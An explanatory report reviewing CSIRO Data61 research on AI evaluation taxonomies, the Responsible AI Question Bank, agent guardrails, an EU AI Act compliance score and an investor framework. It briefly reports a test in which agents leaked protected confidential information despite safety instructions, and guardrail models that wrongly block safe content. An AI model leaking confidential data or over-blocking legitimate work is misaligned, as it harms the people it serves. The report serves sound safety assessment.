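# Sung Une Lee on AI safety evaluation taxonomies and AI risk assessment frameworks

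## Sung Une Lee's research at CSIRO and how the group classifies AI evaluations

Sung Une Lee is a researcher at Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Lee works on responsible AI, which aims to build and use AI in ways that benefit people and society while keeping its risks low. Lee's work focuses on tools that help people decide whether an AI product is acceptable. Most of these tools are for risk assessment, which means identifying the harms a product might cause and judging how likely and serious each one is. Lee's colleagues have also published a taxonomy that classifies the ways to evaluate an AI product, with risk assessment as one of several.

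Lee worked on data governance, the question of who may decide what about an organisation's data, before moving to AI. Lee wrote most of the early papers, from 2017 to 2019, with Ross Jeffery and Liming Zhu, who has since led Data61. These papers dealt with platforms such as Facebook, where users supply much of the data. In *Data Governance for Platform Ecosystems*, Lee, Zhu and Jeffery (2017) looked at practice at Facebook, YouTube, eBay and Uber, and compared 19 governance models against a list of factors from the literature. A year later, in *Designing Data Governance in Platform Ecosystems*, they examined how a platform might share control and decision rights with its users. Lee's AI work also deals with responsibility that several parties have to divide among themselves, where one firm trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third supplies the product to customers.

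The AI papers begin in May 2023 with the first version of a question bank, an organised set of risk questions from which an assessor picks those that fit a project. A catalogue of accountability metrics followed in November 2023. In August and September 2024, the team published a fuller question bank, an assessment framework for investors and a paper on what it had learned from talking to industry. Journal versions of the question bank and the investor framework appeared in 2025, along with a method for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk of a new system minus the risk of whatever it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

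Lee is first author of the question bank, the investor framework and the safety-case paper, while Boming Xia led the metrics catalogue. According to dblp's *Sung Une Lee*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, the same four people (Xia, Zhu, Qinghua Lu and Yue Liu) co-wrote all five of Lee's responsible-AI papers from 2023 and 2024, and Harsha Perera co-wrote four. The entry covers 2017 to October 2024 and lists no solo papers, so readers outside the team can't tell which views are Lee's own.

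Lu leads Data61's Software Systems Research Group, which has about 40 full-time scientists and engineers. Lu's (2025) overview of the group's work, *Software Systems Research Group*, lists the question bank, the metrics and the evaluation taxonomy as the group's methods.

### Australia's eight principles

The Australian government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, and Lee and colleagues use them as headings in their later tools. They are:

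- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability
- accountability

Contestability means that people significantly affected by an AI system can challenge its use or its results. A developer can agree with all eight principles and still have no way to tell whether a particular product is fair or reliable enough. Someone has to check the product to find out, and the people who do this come from different professions and use the same words for different things.

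### A common vocabulary for checking AI

In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024), Xia, Lu, Zhu and Zhenchang Xing tried to clarify the terminology. The four are Lee's closest collaborators and had recently written the metrics catalogue with Lee, but Lee is not a co-author of the framework. No evaluation taxonomy appears among the titles in CSAuthors' *Sung Une Lee*, a bibliography that runs to late 2025. The closest work is the safety-case paper, in which Lee and colleagues classify claims, arguments and evidence, with test results included only as one type of evidence.

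Xia and colleagues wanted to clear up a real confusion about terminology. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" to mean testing a model on data held back from training, while software engineers use it to mean confirming that a product does what its users want. If a machine-learning engineer reports that validation is complete, a software engineer may well hear a much bigger claim. People in governance have a third approach, because they care mainly about risks to people and society.

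Xia and colleagues use "evaluation" as the umbrella term for any assessment against specific criteria, whether or not the evaluator runs the system. It includes several narrower activities, which are easy to tell apart when applied to a self-parking car.

| Term | What the evaluator does | On a self-parking car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the model or system on chosen cases, ordinary or hostile, and compares its behaviour with the expected behaviour | Park the car many times, in rain, at night and between badly parked vans |
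| Verification | Confirms that it meets specified requirements, with or without running it | Check that the car stops within the distance in its specification |
| Validation | Confirms that it meets the uses and expectations its users have for it | Find out whether drivers can park with it where they need to |
| Benchmarking | Compares performance against predefined standards or reference tasks | Score the recognition model and its rivals on the same public street images |
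| Risk assessment | Identifies events that could lead to harm, with their likelihood and consequences | Judge how often the car might miss a child behind it, and what would follow |
| Impact assessment | Looks for wider and longer-term effects on individuals, communities and society | Ask what self-parking does to traffic, or to the work of parking attendants |

The activities overlap. Testing is one way to verify or validate, but an engineer can also verify source code by reading it against a specification. Xia and colleagues also separate accuracy from correctness. Accuracy is how faithfully a model or system completes its task, and correctness is whether the whole system performs its specified functions and meets its users' expectations. For example, translation software that produces a faithful translation but then loses the second page is accurate but not correct.

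The paper by Xia and colleagues aims to make terms consistent, but two of its definitions don't quite match how it uses the terms. They include risk and impact assessment in their definition of system evaluation but leave both out of model evaluation, which makes sense because the harm a model can do depends on where it is used. Yet their taxonomy has a "Quality/Risk" branch for models, in which evaluators ask how weak robustness, security or fairness could lead to bad outcomes. They also define benchmarks as public datasets and metrics, but later give the EU AI Act, which is a law, as an example. Checking a product against the Act looks more like verification.

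### Components and systems

The taxonomy has two levels. At the component level, evaluators examine each part separately. Xia and colleagues count data as an AI component because it shapes how a model behaves, and they want evaluators to check its accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness, as well as bias and privacy. User interfaces and other ordinary software get the unit tests programmers already use, which check one piece of code at a time.

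Xia and colleagues assess guardrails, the mechanisms that check or limit a model's inputs or outputs, by their inherent qualities rather than by how well they work in a particular system. They look at whether a guardrail carries over to other systems, adapts to local needs, makes sense to users and fits existing standards. Their example of adapting is a car that, when the driver's hands leave the wheel, gives a warning in one region and slows down in another. A guardrail could have all of these qualities and still stop very little, so an evaluator would need to test it inside a system too.

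How a model is evaluated depends on whether it is narrow or general AI. Narrow AI performs a specific task or set of tasks in one domain. General AI, such as a large language model, can handle a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never intended. Evaluators check a narrow model for quality, risk and accuracy. The parking car's recognition model has a known task, so an evaluator can collect suitable images, label them with the right answers and count the model's mistakes.

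Nobody can write that list for a general model, so Xia and colleagues add capability evaluation, which covers planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous capabilities. Benchmarks first measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Testers then red-team the model, deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, to find hazards that no benchmark designer thought of. In their 2026 safety-case paper, Lee and colleagues also start from the premise that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas an aircraft engineer specifies the behaviour beforehand.

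Restricting capability evaluation to general AI may be too simple. A model that designs drug molecules is narrow by this definition, but someone could use it to design poisons. An evaluator might catch that under risk, but the framework does not require anyone to look for unintended abilities in a narrow model. Xia and colleagues themselves mention highly capable narrow AI among the reasons safety evaluation has become urgent.

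System-level evaluation covers the whole product, including the models and the ordinary software, tools, users and safeguards around them. Usability and maintainability also matter at this level, and the test cases run through the entire system. A language model with a web browser and permission to run code can do much more than the same model limited to producing text. For general AI, Xia and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess how tools, guardrails and user interactions change what the system can do compared with the model alone.

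They base their argument for the system level on the parking car. A good object-recognition model does not make the car safe, they point out, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. Some numbers invented for this report illustrate the difference between testing the model and testing the car. Suppose the model reads the scene correctly in 999 of 1,000 parking attempts, the steering follows its path in 990, and the brakes respond in time in 990. If these faults are independent and any one of them spoils the attempt, the car succeeds in 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 of attempts, or about 97.9%. The car would fail about 21 times per 1,000 attempts, but a test of the model alone would show only one failure.

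The car can also fail when every part works. If the model takes half a second to process an image and a child is walking behind the car at one metre per second, the steering software receives a position that is half a metre out of date, even though the model labels the child perfectly. The car can also be safer than its camera model if a simple ultrasonic sensor stops it before contact. The model's score therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the car's safety.

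The half-second delay is a fault in how the parts fit together. Xia and colleagues call the integration of AI and non-AI components critical but put it outside the scope of their paper, which is a strange omission from an argument for looking at whole systems. Under their scheme, testers could find the delay only in system-level tests, after the parts are already in the car.

Their main point has still held up well. Two years later, Singapore's AI Safety Institute made the same criticism in its post *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which says that much evaluation research has focused on models, while people use AI through the applications built on top of them.

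### Who should do the checking

The last part of the framework maps evaluations to the stages of an AI system's development and to the organisations and people involved. Xia and colleagues adapted it from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. They distinguish six roles:

- A producer designs, develops, tests and supplies AI technology, including models. For the parking car this might be the firm that trains the recognition model.
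- A provider offers products or services that run on AI, as the carmaker does.
- A partner supplies related services such as data, system integration or auditing.
- A deployer makes the system or its outputs available to users. A car-sharing company would be one.
- A user relies on the system, like the driver. An organisation can be user and deployer at once.
- An affected entity feels the consequences of the system's decisions, whether or not it chose to use it. The child behind the car belongs here.

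Xia and colleagues object that producers tend to evaluate internally and leave the others out, which makes it hard to see what they checked and to hold anyone responsible. Producers also miss out on what the others know. For example, the car-sharing company may know that its cars are parked overnight in cramped underground garages, where the firm that trained the model may never have tested it.

The division of roles also causes problems after release. Lee and colleagues note in the safety-case paper that many AI applications depend on proprietary language models that another company maintains and may update without notice. An update can leave a deployer running a different system from the one it evaluated.

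### What the framework leaves open

The framework is conceptual, and Xia and colleagues report no trial of it. They did not take an AI product through the checks or compare a team that used the framework with one that did not, so their paper gives no evidence that it helps anyone find more faults. The framework also sets no pass marks. It specifies that a general AI system needs red teaming, but not how much, or what result should stop a release.

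The group acknowledges that its taxonomy does not fully deal with how its dimensions interact (model versus system, and general versus context-specific), and leaves an integrated framework to later work. Some of the group's later research has focused on practical testing. Data61 researchers contributed expertise to an international exercise on AI agents, which are systems that use a large general-purpose model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the participants wanted better shared ways to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. Xia, now a research fellow at the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide, works on evaluating agents continuously through their lifecycle, according to the University of Adelaide's *Team*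 page.

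## The Responsible AI Question Bank and its use on projects and agents

Lee and colleagues built the question bank for organisations that want to assess an AI project's risks but don't know what to ask. CSIRO's *Helping businesses manage responsible AI* reports that most businesses have no process for dealing with badly implemented AI, and offers the bank as part of the solution. An assessor picks questions from the bank, asks the people who run or build the project, and uses their answers to judge what might go wrong.

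The bank has two main versions. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), short for "question bank for AI risk assessment", presents 293 questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number to 245 and shows how to apply the bank to AI agents.

### Where the questions come from

The team collected existing questions instead of starting from scratch. A literature review led by Xia, without Lee, had found 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk. Lee and colleagues wanted frameworks that had worldwide recognition, contained actual questions and represented different regions as well as industry. They chose five:

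- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI
- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment
- the AI Assurance Framework of New South Wales, an Australian state
- Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide

None of the five comes from Asia, Africa or Latin America, so the regional spread is narrower than the selection rule suggests.

The team collected 382 questions from the five frameworks, then merged and refined them into 293. Every original question kept an internal number, so users can trace a merged question back to its source. The team sorted the questions under Australia's eight ethics principles and grouped them into categories and sub-categories. For example, accountability has an auditability category, with a sub-category for traceability and logging. One question in that sub-category, from the EU list, is whether the project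 has mechanisms for logging the system's processes and outcomes.

The questions still reflect their sources. One Canadian question is whether the audit trail identifies the authority named in legislation, which makes sense for a government department but not for a start-up. Some questions from NIST and New South Wales are about the extent of a risk, while many from the EU are about whether a team has taken a particular step. Assessors therefore get a mix of judgements and yes/no answers, which are hard to add up.

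For the 2024 version, the team added questions from the EU AI Act and from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The total number of questions still fell, to 245, while the number of categories fell from 31 to 26 and sub-categories from 68 to 65.

### Why some principles get so few questions

The 2024 bank has 57 questions on accountability and four on contestability. The 2023 version was already uneven:

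| Principle | Questions in 2023 | Source frameworks, out of five |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 71 | 5 |
| Reliability and safety | 49 | 4 |
| Privacy protection and security | 46 | 5 |
| Fairness | 38 | 5 |
| Accountability | 36 | 5 |
| Transparency and explainability | 30 | 5 |
| Human-centred values | 19 | 4 |
| Contestability | 4 | 2 |

Much of the imbalance comes from the source frameworks. Only two of the five had questions that the team placed under contestability, while all five covered accountability. The later additions probably increased the gap, because a standard for managing AI has a lot to do with roles, records and oversight.

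Each category of questions belongs to exactly one principle, and the 2023 version put redress under accountability. Redress means putting things right for someone the system has harmed, which is close to what a person challenging a decision wants. An assessor who looked only under contestability would miss the redress questions.

In the 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues suggested that themes with more questions have more potential risks. I don't think the number of questions can support that, since it mostly reflects what people chose to ask about when they wrote the five frameworks behind the bank. A person wrongly refused a welfare payment, for example, may care about contestability more than any other theme, however many questions it has.

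### Questions for executives, managers and developers

Asking all 245 questions about every project is impractical, so the team gave each question a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 questions are broad and meant for executives, level 2 for senior managers, and level 3 for the practitioners who build the system.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the levels with interpretability, or how well people can understand the way a system reaches its results. At level 1, an executive answers whether all users can understand the outcome. At level 2, a manager answers whether the team designed the system with interpretability in mind from the start. The 2024 version assigns this question to the project's design stage. At level 3, developers answer whether, when choosing a model, they looked for the simplest and most interpretable one they could use.

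Suppose a lender uses AI to decide on loans. The executive answers yes, because every rejected customer gets a letter with reasons. The manager admits that interpretability came up only after the team had chosen its model, and the developers never tried a simpler one. The letters may then be plausible guesses about a model that nobody at the company understands, which the executive's answer alone would not have shown.

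The 2023 paper also describes an order for asking the questions. The assessor decides which principles to cover, opens the first category and asks its level 1 question, then either moves on to the next category or works through all the questions beneath that one. Skipping the lower-level questions saves a lot of time but relies heavily on the executive's answer. At the lender, an assessor who accepted the first yes and moved on would never have questioned the developers.

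### The trial on eight research projects

Lee and colleagues tried the bank in January and February 2023 on eight AI projects at a national research organisation. One project used AI for drug discovery and another was developing a design tool for AI. All were at an early stage, when a team can still change its plans easily.

The assessments took place in two rounds. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and involved a risk assessor, one or two observers and one to four interviewees. The assessor used three to five questions per principle. An interview that covered all eight principles would therefore include 24 to 40 questions, roughly a tenth of the bank, with two to four minutes for each answer.

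The team recorded the risks it found and their causes in a register, and graded the risks on a 3×3 matrix. The matrix combines three levels of likelihood with three levels of consequence, so harms that are both likely and serious get the highest grade.

Accountability had the most medium and high risks. Two of the projects also had high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency. Most projects had low risks in contestability, but this result deserves some caution because the bank had only four questions on the subject and early research projects may not yet have made decisions about anyone.

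The most concrete success came from the drug-discovery project, whose lead noticed an intellectual-property issue that the project had overlooked. Participants also complained that the bank was too long and that some questions, such as those about monitoring a finished product, were premature for projects at such an early stage.

The team responded by labelling questions by development stage. CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment* now has an interactive version that users can filter by lifecycle phase and risk category. Filtering probably helps more than the cut from 293 questions to 245, a reduction of only 16%.

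Lee and colleagues report no comparison with an assessment made without the bank. The drug-discovery lead might have spotted the same issue in a 90-minute conversation with any outsider who asked sensible questions. The trial shows that people can use a selection from the bank in an interview and find some of it useful, but not that they find more risks than they would with a shorter checklist or one of the five source frameworks.

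A better test would have two assessors examine the same projects separately, one with the bank and one without, and then compare the risks they found. Using assessors from outside the team would also help, since the people who built the tool also ran the assessments in this trial. The trial took place more than a year before the 2024 version, so it can't show whether the stage labels or the new legal questions work.

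In the 2023 paper's second, smaller case study, developers of a prototype chatbot for AI risk assessment used some of the bank's questions in their tool. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT and drew on several hundred records of AI incidents. The developers pointed out that the bank had no concrete risk metrics, so an assessor could collect good answers and still have no agreed way to turn them into a grade. Lee and colleagues accepted the criticism and planned to work on scoring.

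### The checkbox objection

A team under deadline pressure can treat any list of questions as boxes to tick. This is a serious objection to the Question Bank because so many of its questions are easy to answer with "yes". Lee and colleagues discuss the problem and reply that answers need supporting evidence.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A team can easily claim that outsiders can audit its system, whereas an assessor can read and dispute an auditor's report. But the assessor must be competent and have some idea of how much evidence is enough. A team can also have excellent evidence of the wrong thing, such as a signed policy that has no effect on what its software does.

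Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its AI agent still has no meaningful controls when it runs. In Koch's example, an agent buys supplies for a company. It compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends them for approval, and a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. Checking each order separately may not be enough, because two €3,000 orders to the same supplier would each pass even though together they exceed the limit.

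### Questions for AI agents

In the 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues apply the bank to agents through questions about five components. They took the components from *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (2023), a design template for agents by Lu and others, though not Lee. Koch's purchasing agent makes it easier to see what each component is for:

| Component | Purpose | Possible use in the purchasing agent |
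|---|---|---|
| Continuous risk assessor | Monitors risks while the agent runs | Spots a sudden rise in orders to one supplier |
| Black box recorder | Records what happens at runtime | Keeps the quotes, the agent's actions and the resulting order |
| Explainer | Helps people understand the agent and its results | Gives a buyer the reasons for a supplier's ranking |
| Multimodal guardrail | Checks or limits inputs and outputs of several kinds, such as text and images | Stops an order to an unapproved supplier, including one named in a scanned quote |
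| Registry of components | Keeps track of the agent's parts and where they came from | Identifies the version of the language model that ranked the quotes |

The registry could help when an outside company updates a language model without notice, because the deployer can at least compare the new version with its record of the one it assessed.

The team wrote these questions after the eight-project trial, so the trial provides no evidence of how well they work. The questions also focus on parts of an agent, and a part such as a guardrail can be present without doing its job.

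### What a guardrail checks

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes guardrails in much more detail than the question bank does. The paper, written by Lee's colleagues but not Lee, reviews 32 studies of guardrails for agents.

A guardrail can check the user's request and the agent's goals, plans, memory, tool use, intermediate results and final output. Shamsujjoha and colleagues list 13 actions it can then take, including blocking a request, removing personal data, flagging an unusual transaction for a person to review, and sending the agent back to an earlier step. Hard guardrails apply without exception, while soft ones allow flexibility depending on the circumstances.

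The group judges a guardrail by its generalisability, customisability, interpretability and alignment with standards, the four properties in the evaluation framework by Xia and colleagues. These properties can conflict. A guardrail that handles images as well as text covers more situations, but its complexity makes the final outputs hard to explain, according to the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which Lee did not co-write. The catalogue adds that gathering varied, high-quality data for such a guardrail can take a lot of resources.

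Alignment with standards has limits too. Koch points out that a guardrail can easily check whether a supplier is on an approved list, because the rule is clear and the information is available before the order goes out. It is much harder to check automatically that supplier rankings are fair and contestable, so Koch would leave that to the system's design, regular audits and human review.

### What a yes/no answer leaves out

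An assessor learns little from a team's truthful answer that its agent has a guardrail, as a test in *CoSec* (2026) shows. Two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on the same language model and received the same safety instruction, which told them to protect confidential information within communities and to complete harmless tasks without disclosing it.

Over 208 scenarios, OpenClaw's violation rate fell from 82.69% to 58.65% with the instruction, while Hermes's stayed at 96.15%. Neither agent became less useful, since both completed slightly more of the harmless tasks. Both teams could have answered yes to the question, even though Hermes did not improve and OpenClaw still failed in more than half the scenarios and sometimes repeated protected details when refusing.

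This guardrail was only an instruction, and a separate program that checks permissions might work better. *CoSec* recommends such checks before an agent writes, shares or passes on information. An assessor would therefore need to know what kind of guardrail the team has and how it performed on the agent being assessed.

A guardrail's performance also depends on two kinds of error: letting something harmful through and blocking something harmless. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models and found large differences in how they traded one error against the other. Some, including LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content. A guardrail like that on the purchasing agent might stop so many legitimate orders that staff look for a way around it.

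The agent's own records aren't enough to calculate a guardrail's error rates. If the guardrail blocks 50 of 1,000 purchase orders, the log doesn't show how many of the 50 were harmless or how many of the other 950 were bad. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail system for agents, also distinguishes block rates, which can point to cases worth investigating, from error rates, which require cases with known answers or independent judgements.

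Shamsujjoha and colleagues propose using several layers of guardrails, so that one catches what another misses. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If two guardrails each miss 10 of 100 bad orders and their mistakes are independent, only about one bad order gets past both. If the guardrails run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all 10 might. Shamsujjoha and colleagues did not test their design in operation, so it is unknown how often its guardrails would miss the same errors.

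The evidence requirement lets assessors ask for more than a "yes" answer. They could request both error rates, measured on the agent the company plans to use, and ask how often the layers fail on the same cases. Koch would also have a named person responsible for each control, so that someone is accountable when it fails.

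## Scoring the answers for legal compliance and for investors

The developers who built a chatbot on the question bank had no way to grade the answers. Lee and colleagues have since published a score for compliance with the EU AI Act and a framework investors can use to rate companies. The investor framework also draws on a catalogue of metrics that Lee helped compile.

### A score for the EU AI Act

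The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets credit. In the 2024 question-bank paper, Lee and colleagues identified 21 requirements for high-risk systems. These include risk management, checks for gaps and bias in the data, record keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, cybersecurity and registration in an EU database. They matched each requirement to at least one question in the bank. A company answers each question with yes, no or "not applicable".

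Each yes answer earns one point and each no earns zero. The score, S, is the total across 21 questions. The company chooses the threshold, T, that separates partial compliance from non-compliance.

| Score | Rating |
|---|---|
| S = 21 | Full compliance |
| T ≤ S < 21 | Partial compliance |
| S < T | Non-compliant |

The sum in the printed formula mistakenly stops at question 10. The 10 may be left over from the investor framework, which has a nearly identical formula for ten indicators. A tool that used the formula as printed could never score a system as fully compliant.

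Suppose a lender sets T at 15 for the AI system that decides on its loans. The system meets 20 requirements, but the lender has no risk management for it. Its score of 20 makes it partially compliant, as would a score of 15. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the AI Office can fine the operators it supervises for infringing any provision that applies to them, so excellent records don't make up for missing risk management.

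Every question also has the same weight, so registering a system in a database counts as much as letting people overrule it. The human-oversight requirement alone covers monitoring, over-reliance on the system, and the ability to override or stop it. If the lender's staff can reverse a decision but can't stop the system, neither yes nor no is fully accurate.

The "not applicable" option can prevent a system from being rated fully compliant even when it meets every requirement that applies. If the lender answers yes to 19 questions and "not applicable" to two, S is 19 and the system is only partially compliant. This happens because Lee and colleagues exempt such answers from scoring but still require 21 points for full compliance. Comparing the score with the number of applicable questions would fix this, giving the lender 19 out of 19. The threshold would also have to move, from 15 out of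 21 to about 14 out of 19. But a team could then improve its rating by marking awkward questions "not applicable", so an assessor would need a reason for each of those answers.

The list of "no" answers is probably more useful than the total score. Each question is linked to a legal requirement, so the lender can see from the list that it needs risk management and start work on it, which it couldn't do from a score of 20 alone.

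### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were running late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

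Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If the lender's system is in use before December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if the lender significantly changes its design after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A score calculated now therefore helps a company prepare but doesn't show whether it is breaking the high-risk rules.

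Lee and colleagues also worked from the Act as it stood in 2024. It has since been amended and no longer applies directly to products under the EU's machinery rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management, which only the very smallest could use before. The 21 requirements therefore need to be checked against the amended text before they are used.

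### The accountability metrics

A compliance score depends on someone being able to check the answers. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to specify what an assessor should look for under one principle, accountability. They wanted to address responsibility being divided among many firms, companies blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of a system while avoiding liability for it.

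The team searched five academic databases and the proceedings of a specialist conference, and kept 40 studies from the 254 results. It added 24 non-academic documents, found through Google, six well-known governance frameworks and the references in other documents. One researcher sorted the material into themes and three others reviewed that work.

The catalogue contains 11 process metrics, which cover what an organisation does. Resource metrics cover the laws, guidance and tools it can use, while product metrics cover the documents and system features that result. Xia and colleagues divide accountability into three parts:

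| Part | What an assessor wants to know | Process metrics | Examples of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the system? | Roles, governance committee, risk tolerance, training, capability assessment | Contracts, policies, training certificates |
| Auditability | What did they do, and can they show it? | Records of the data, model and system; auditing | Logs, audit reports |
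| Redressability | How do they put things right? | Incident reporting and response, built-in redundancy | Incident records, backup components |

Most of these metrics are practices that an assessor marks as present or absent, rather than numerical measures. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and had not yet finished testing the metrics with users. The catalogue therefore doesn't give the chatbot's developers the grading system they were missing, but it lets an assessor ask for evidence instead of accepting a yes, because each practice should produce a document or a system feature.

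Training certificates, for example, can show how many of the lender's staff have completed a course on responsible AI, but not whether a loan officer would notice the system rejecting people unfairly. Xia and colleagues also recommend capability assessments with exams, practical exercises and scenarios, which come closer to testing this. Even so, someone who spots the problem in an exam may let it pass when busy at work.

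Similarly, data records can be complete and accurate even when the data is unsuitable for its purpose. An auditor might learn from them that the lender trained its model only on customers it had approved in the past, which should prompt questions about the people it turned away.

Redundancy is the strangest item in the catalogue. Xia and colleagues give the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which uses two AI chips that have to agree on a decision. The second chip helps if the first fails, but not if both make the same mistake, which is also a limit of layered guardrails. It's also hard to see how redundancy provides redress. The team defines redressability to include compensation, yet the lender could satisfy both metrics in this part without paying anything to a customer it had wrongly rejected.

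### Interviews with 28 companies

Investors can put pressure on companies in ways that researchers can't. Many already examine environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors alongside a company's finances. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that adds responsible AI to these assessments. CSIRO researchers developed it with Alphinity Investment Management, an Australian investment firm, and two Alphinity staff are co-authors of the paper.

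The team first interviewed 28 Australian and global companies in eight sectors between April and September 2023. It chose the sectors and companies in a workshop, where the investors and a senior industry expert strongly influenced the priorities. An investor asked about broader ESG matters and an AI researcher asked about responsible AI, using five to ten questions from the question bank, adapted to each company's sector and products.

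About 40% of the companies (roughly 11) had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10% (roughly three) had published one. In the question-bank paper, Lee and colleagues attribute the 10% figure to "a recent report", which is from this same project, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

The 10% figure also isn't an estimate for companies in general, because the team picked companies that interested investors and 34% of those it invited declined. Some declined because they had done little with AI, and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. That implies about 42 invitations and 14 refusals. If none of the companies that refused had a public policy, the share among all those invited would be about 7%.

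Data privacy and cybersecurity were the most common concerns. Nobody raised human rights or modern slavery, and many companies had not thought about managing AI risks through the products they buy. About 42% of the companies had at least one director with strong AI knowledge. The interviews involved sensitive information, so the team did not record them, and these findings are based on notes. The investors and the AI researchers analysed the notes separately before combining their conclusions, which gives some protection against one group's assumptions.

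### From a sector to a company's rating

The framework starts with sectors, so that investors can decide which ones to examine. The team analysed 27 uses of AI, three in each of nine sectors. For each use, an investor considers its risk level under regulation, its effects on nine environmental and social topics, and whether those effects could spread through an industry or the whole economy. Credit scoring, for example, affects carbon emissions, diversity, human rights, labour, customers and privacy. That gives it a medium impact, though the team judged that its effects could spread through the economic system.

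The three judgements produce a rating for "materiality", meaning how much the use of AI should matter to an investor. Lee and colleagues give a formula that adds three scores, but they don't give the numbers behind labels such as "medium risk", so readers can't recalculate the ratings. Energy had the highest materiality and telecommunications the lowest.

The impact level depends on how many topics a use of AI affects, whether for better or worse, so eight benefits count the same as eight harms. This is reasonable for deciding what deserves attention, but an investor who used the ratings to avoid harmful companies could easily exclude companies whose AI is beneficial.

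Next, the investor checks a company against ten governance indicators, including whether the board is responsible for AI, whether at least one director has strong technology experience, whether the company has a public policy, and whether it tracks AI incidents. Each indicator is worth one point, and eight or more is a "high" score. A company could get eight points without tracking incidents or having rules for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and the legal compliance score has the same weakness.

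The last component, the deep dive, has 42 questions under Australia's eight ethics principles. Investors can filter them by ESG topic, type of AI system, and whether a company develops or buys AI. Choosing carbon emissions leaves four questions, three about the environmental effects of AI and one about risks from suppliers. For high-risk AI, the framework has 17 mandatory questions and five optional ones. The mandatory questions reflect legal requirements, although companies don't yet have to meet the EU's high-risk rules.

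### Following one question to its metric

The lead question under accountability is whether a company has made someone responsible for AI and its responsible use. One indicator under this question is incident management, where the investor checks whether the company has a clear process for telling outsiders, such as regulators and communities, about serious AI incidents. The suggested metric is the number of incidents the company has reported to them.

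Suppose one lender reported six incidents last year and another reported none. The second lender may have safer AI, but it may also be worse at finding problems or less willing to admit them. Investors could interpret the number better if each lender also disclosed how many serious incidents it knew about and how many of those customers or regulators had discovered first. The framework sets no target for the metric, so investors have to decide for themselves what counts as a good number.

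The investor then gives the answer a score from 0 to 5. A company that discloses nothing gets 0, minimal information earns 1, moderate disclosure earns 2 to 4, and comprehensive disclosure earns 5. The average for each principle suggests a rating:

| Average score | Suggested rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5 or more | Strong |
| 3 to below 4.5 | Moderate |
| 1.5 to below 3 | Weak |
| Below 1.5 | Unacceptable |

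A lender could score 4 for measuring its AI risks, 0 for reporting incidents and 5 for defining people's roles. Its average on these three accountability questions would be 3, or "moderate", even though it had disclosed nothing about incidents. The investor can overrule the suggested rating and probably should in this case.

These scores mainly measure disclosure. A careful company that publishes little will score badly, while one that describes mediocre controls in great detail may score well, so a company rated "strong" is not necessarily safe. Scoring disclosure is still sensible, because investors can't judge what they can't see, and Lee and colleagues want companies to publish more.

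Some of the other metrics need context too. The framework treats lower energy use as better but doesn't adjust for how much work the AI does, so a growing company may look worse even as its systems become more efficient. Accuracy can also mislead. If 10 of 1,000 bank transactions are fraudulent, a model that flags none of them is 99% accurate. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by also listing recall, the share of frauds the model catches, which would be zero here.

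### How good the evidence is

The investors on the team tried successive versions in their own work, and a core group met every week for nearly five months to revise them. Their feedback led to clearer wording, a lead question for each principle and instructions for judging answers. These instructions help with the yes/no problem in the question bank, but Lee and colleagues had not extended them to all 245 questions when they published the 2024 version. The investors' approval is weak evidence that the framework works, because they helped design it.

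The team released the framework in April 2024. The question-bank paper's date of April 2023 must be an error, since the interviews were only beginning then. Within a day of the release, 23 media outlets had covered it. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had downloaded the report, and about 100 had given their contact details to download the toolkit.

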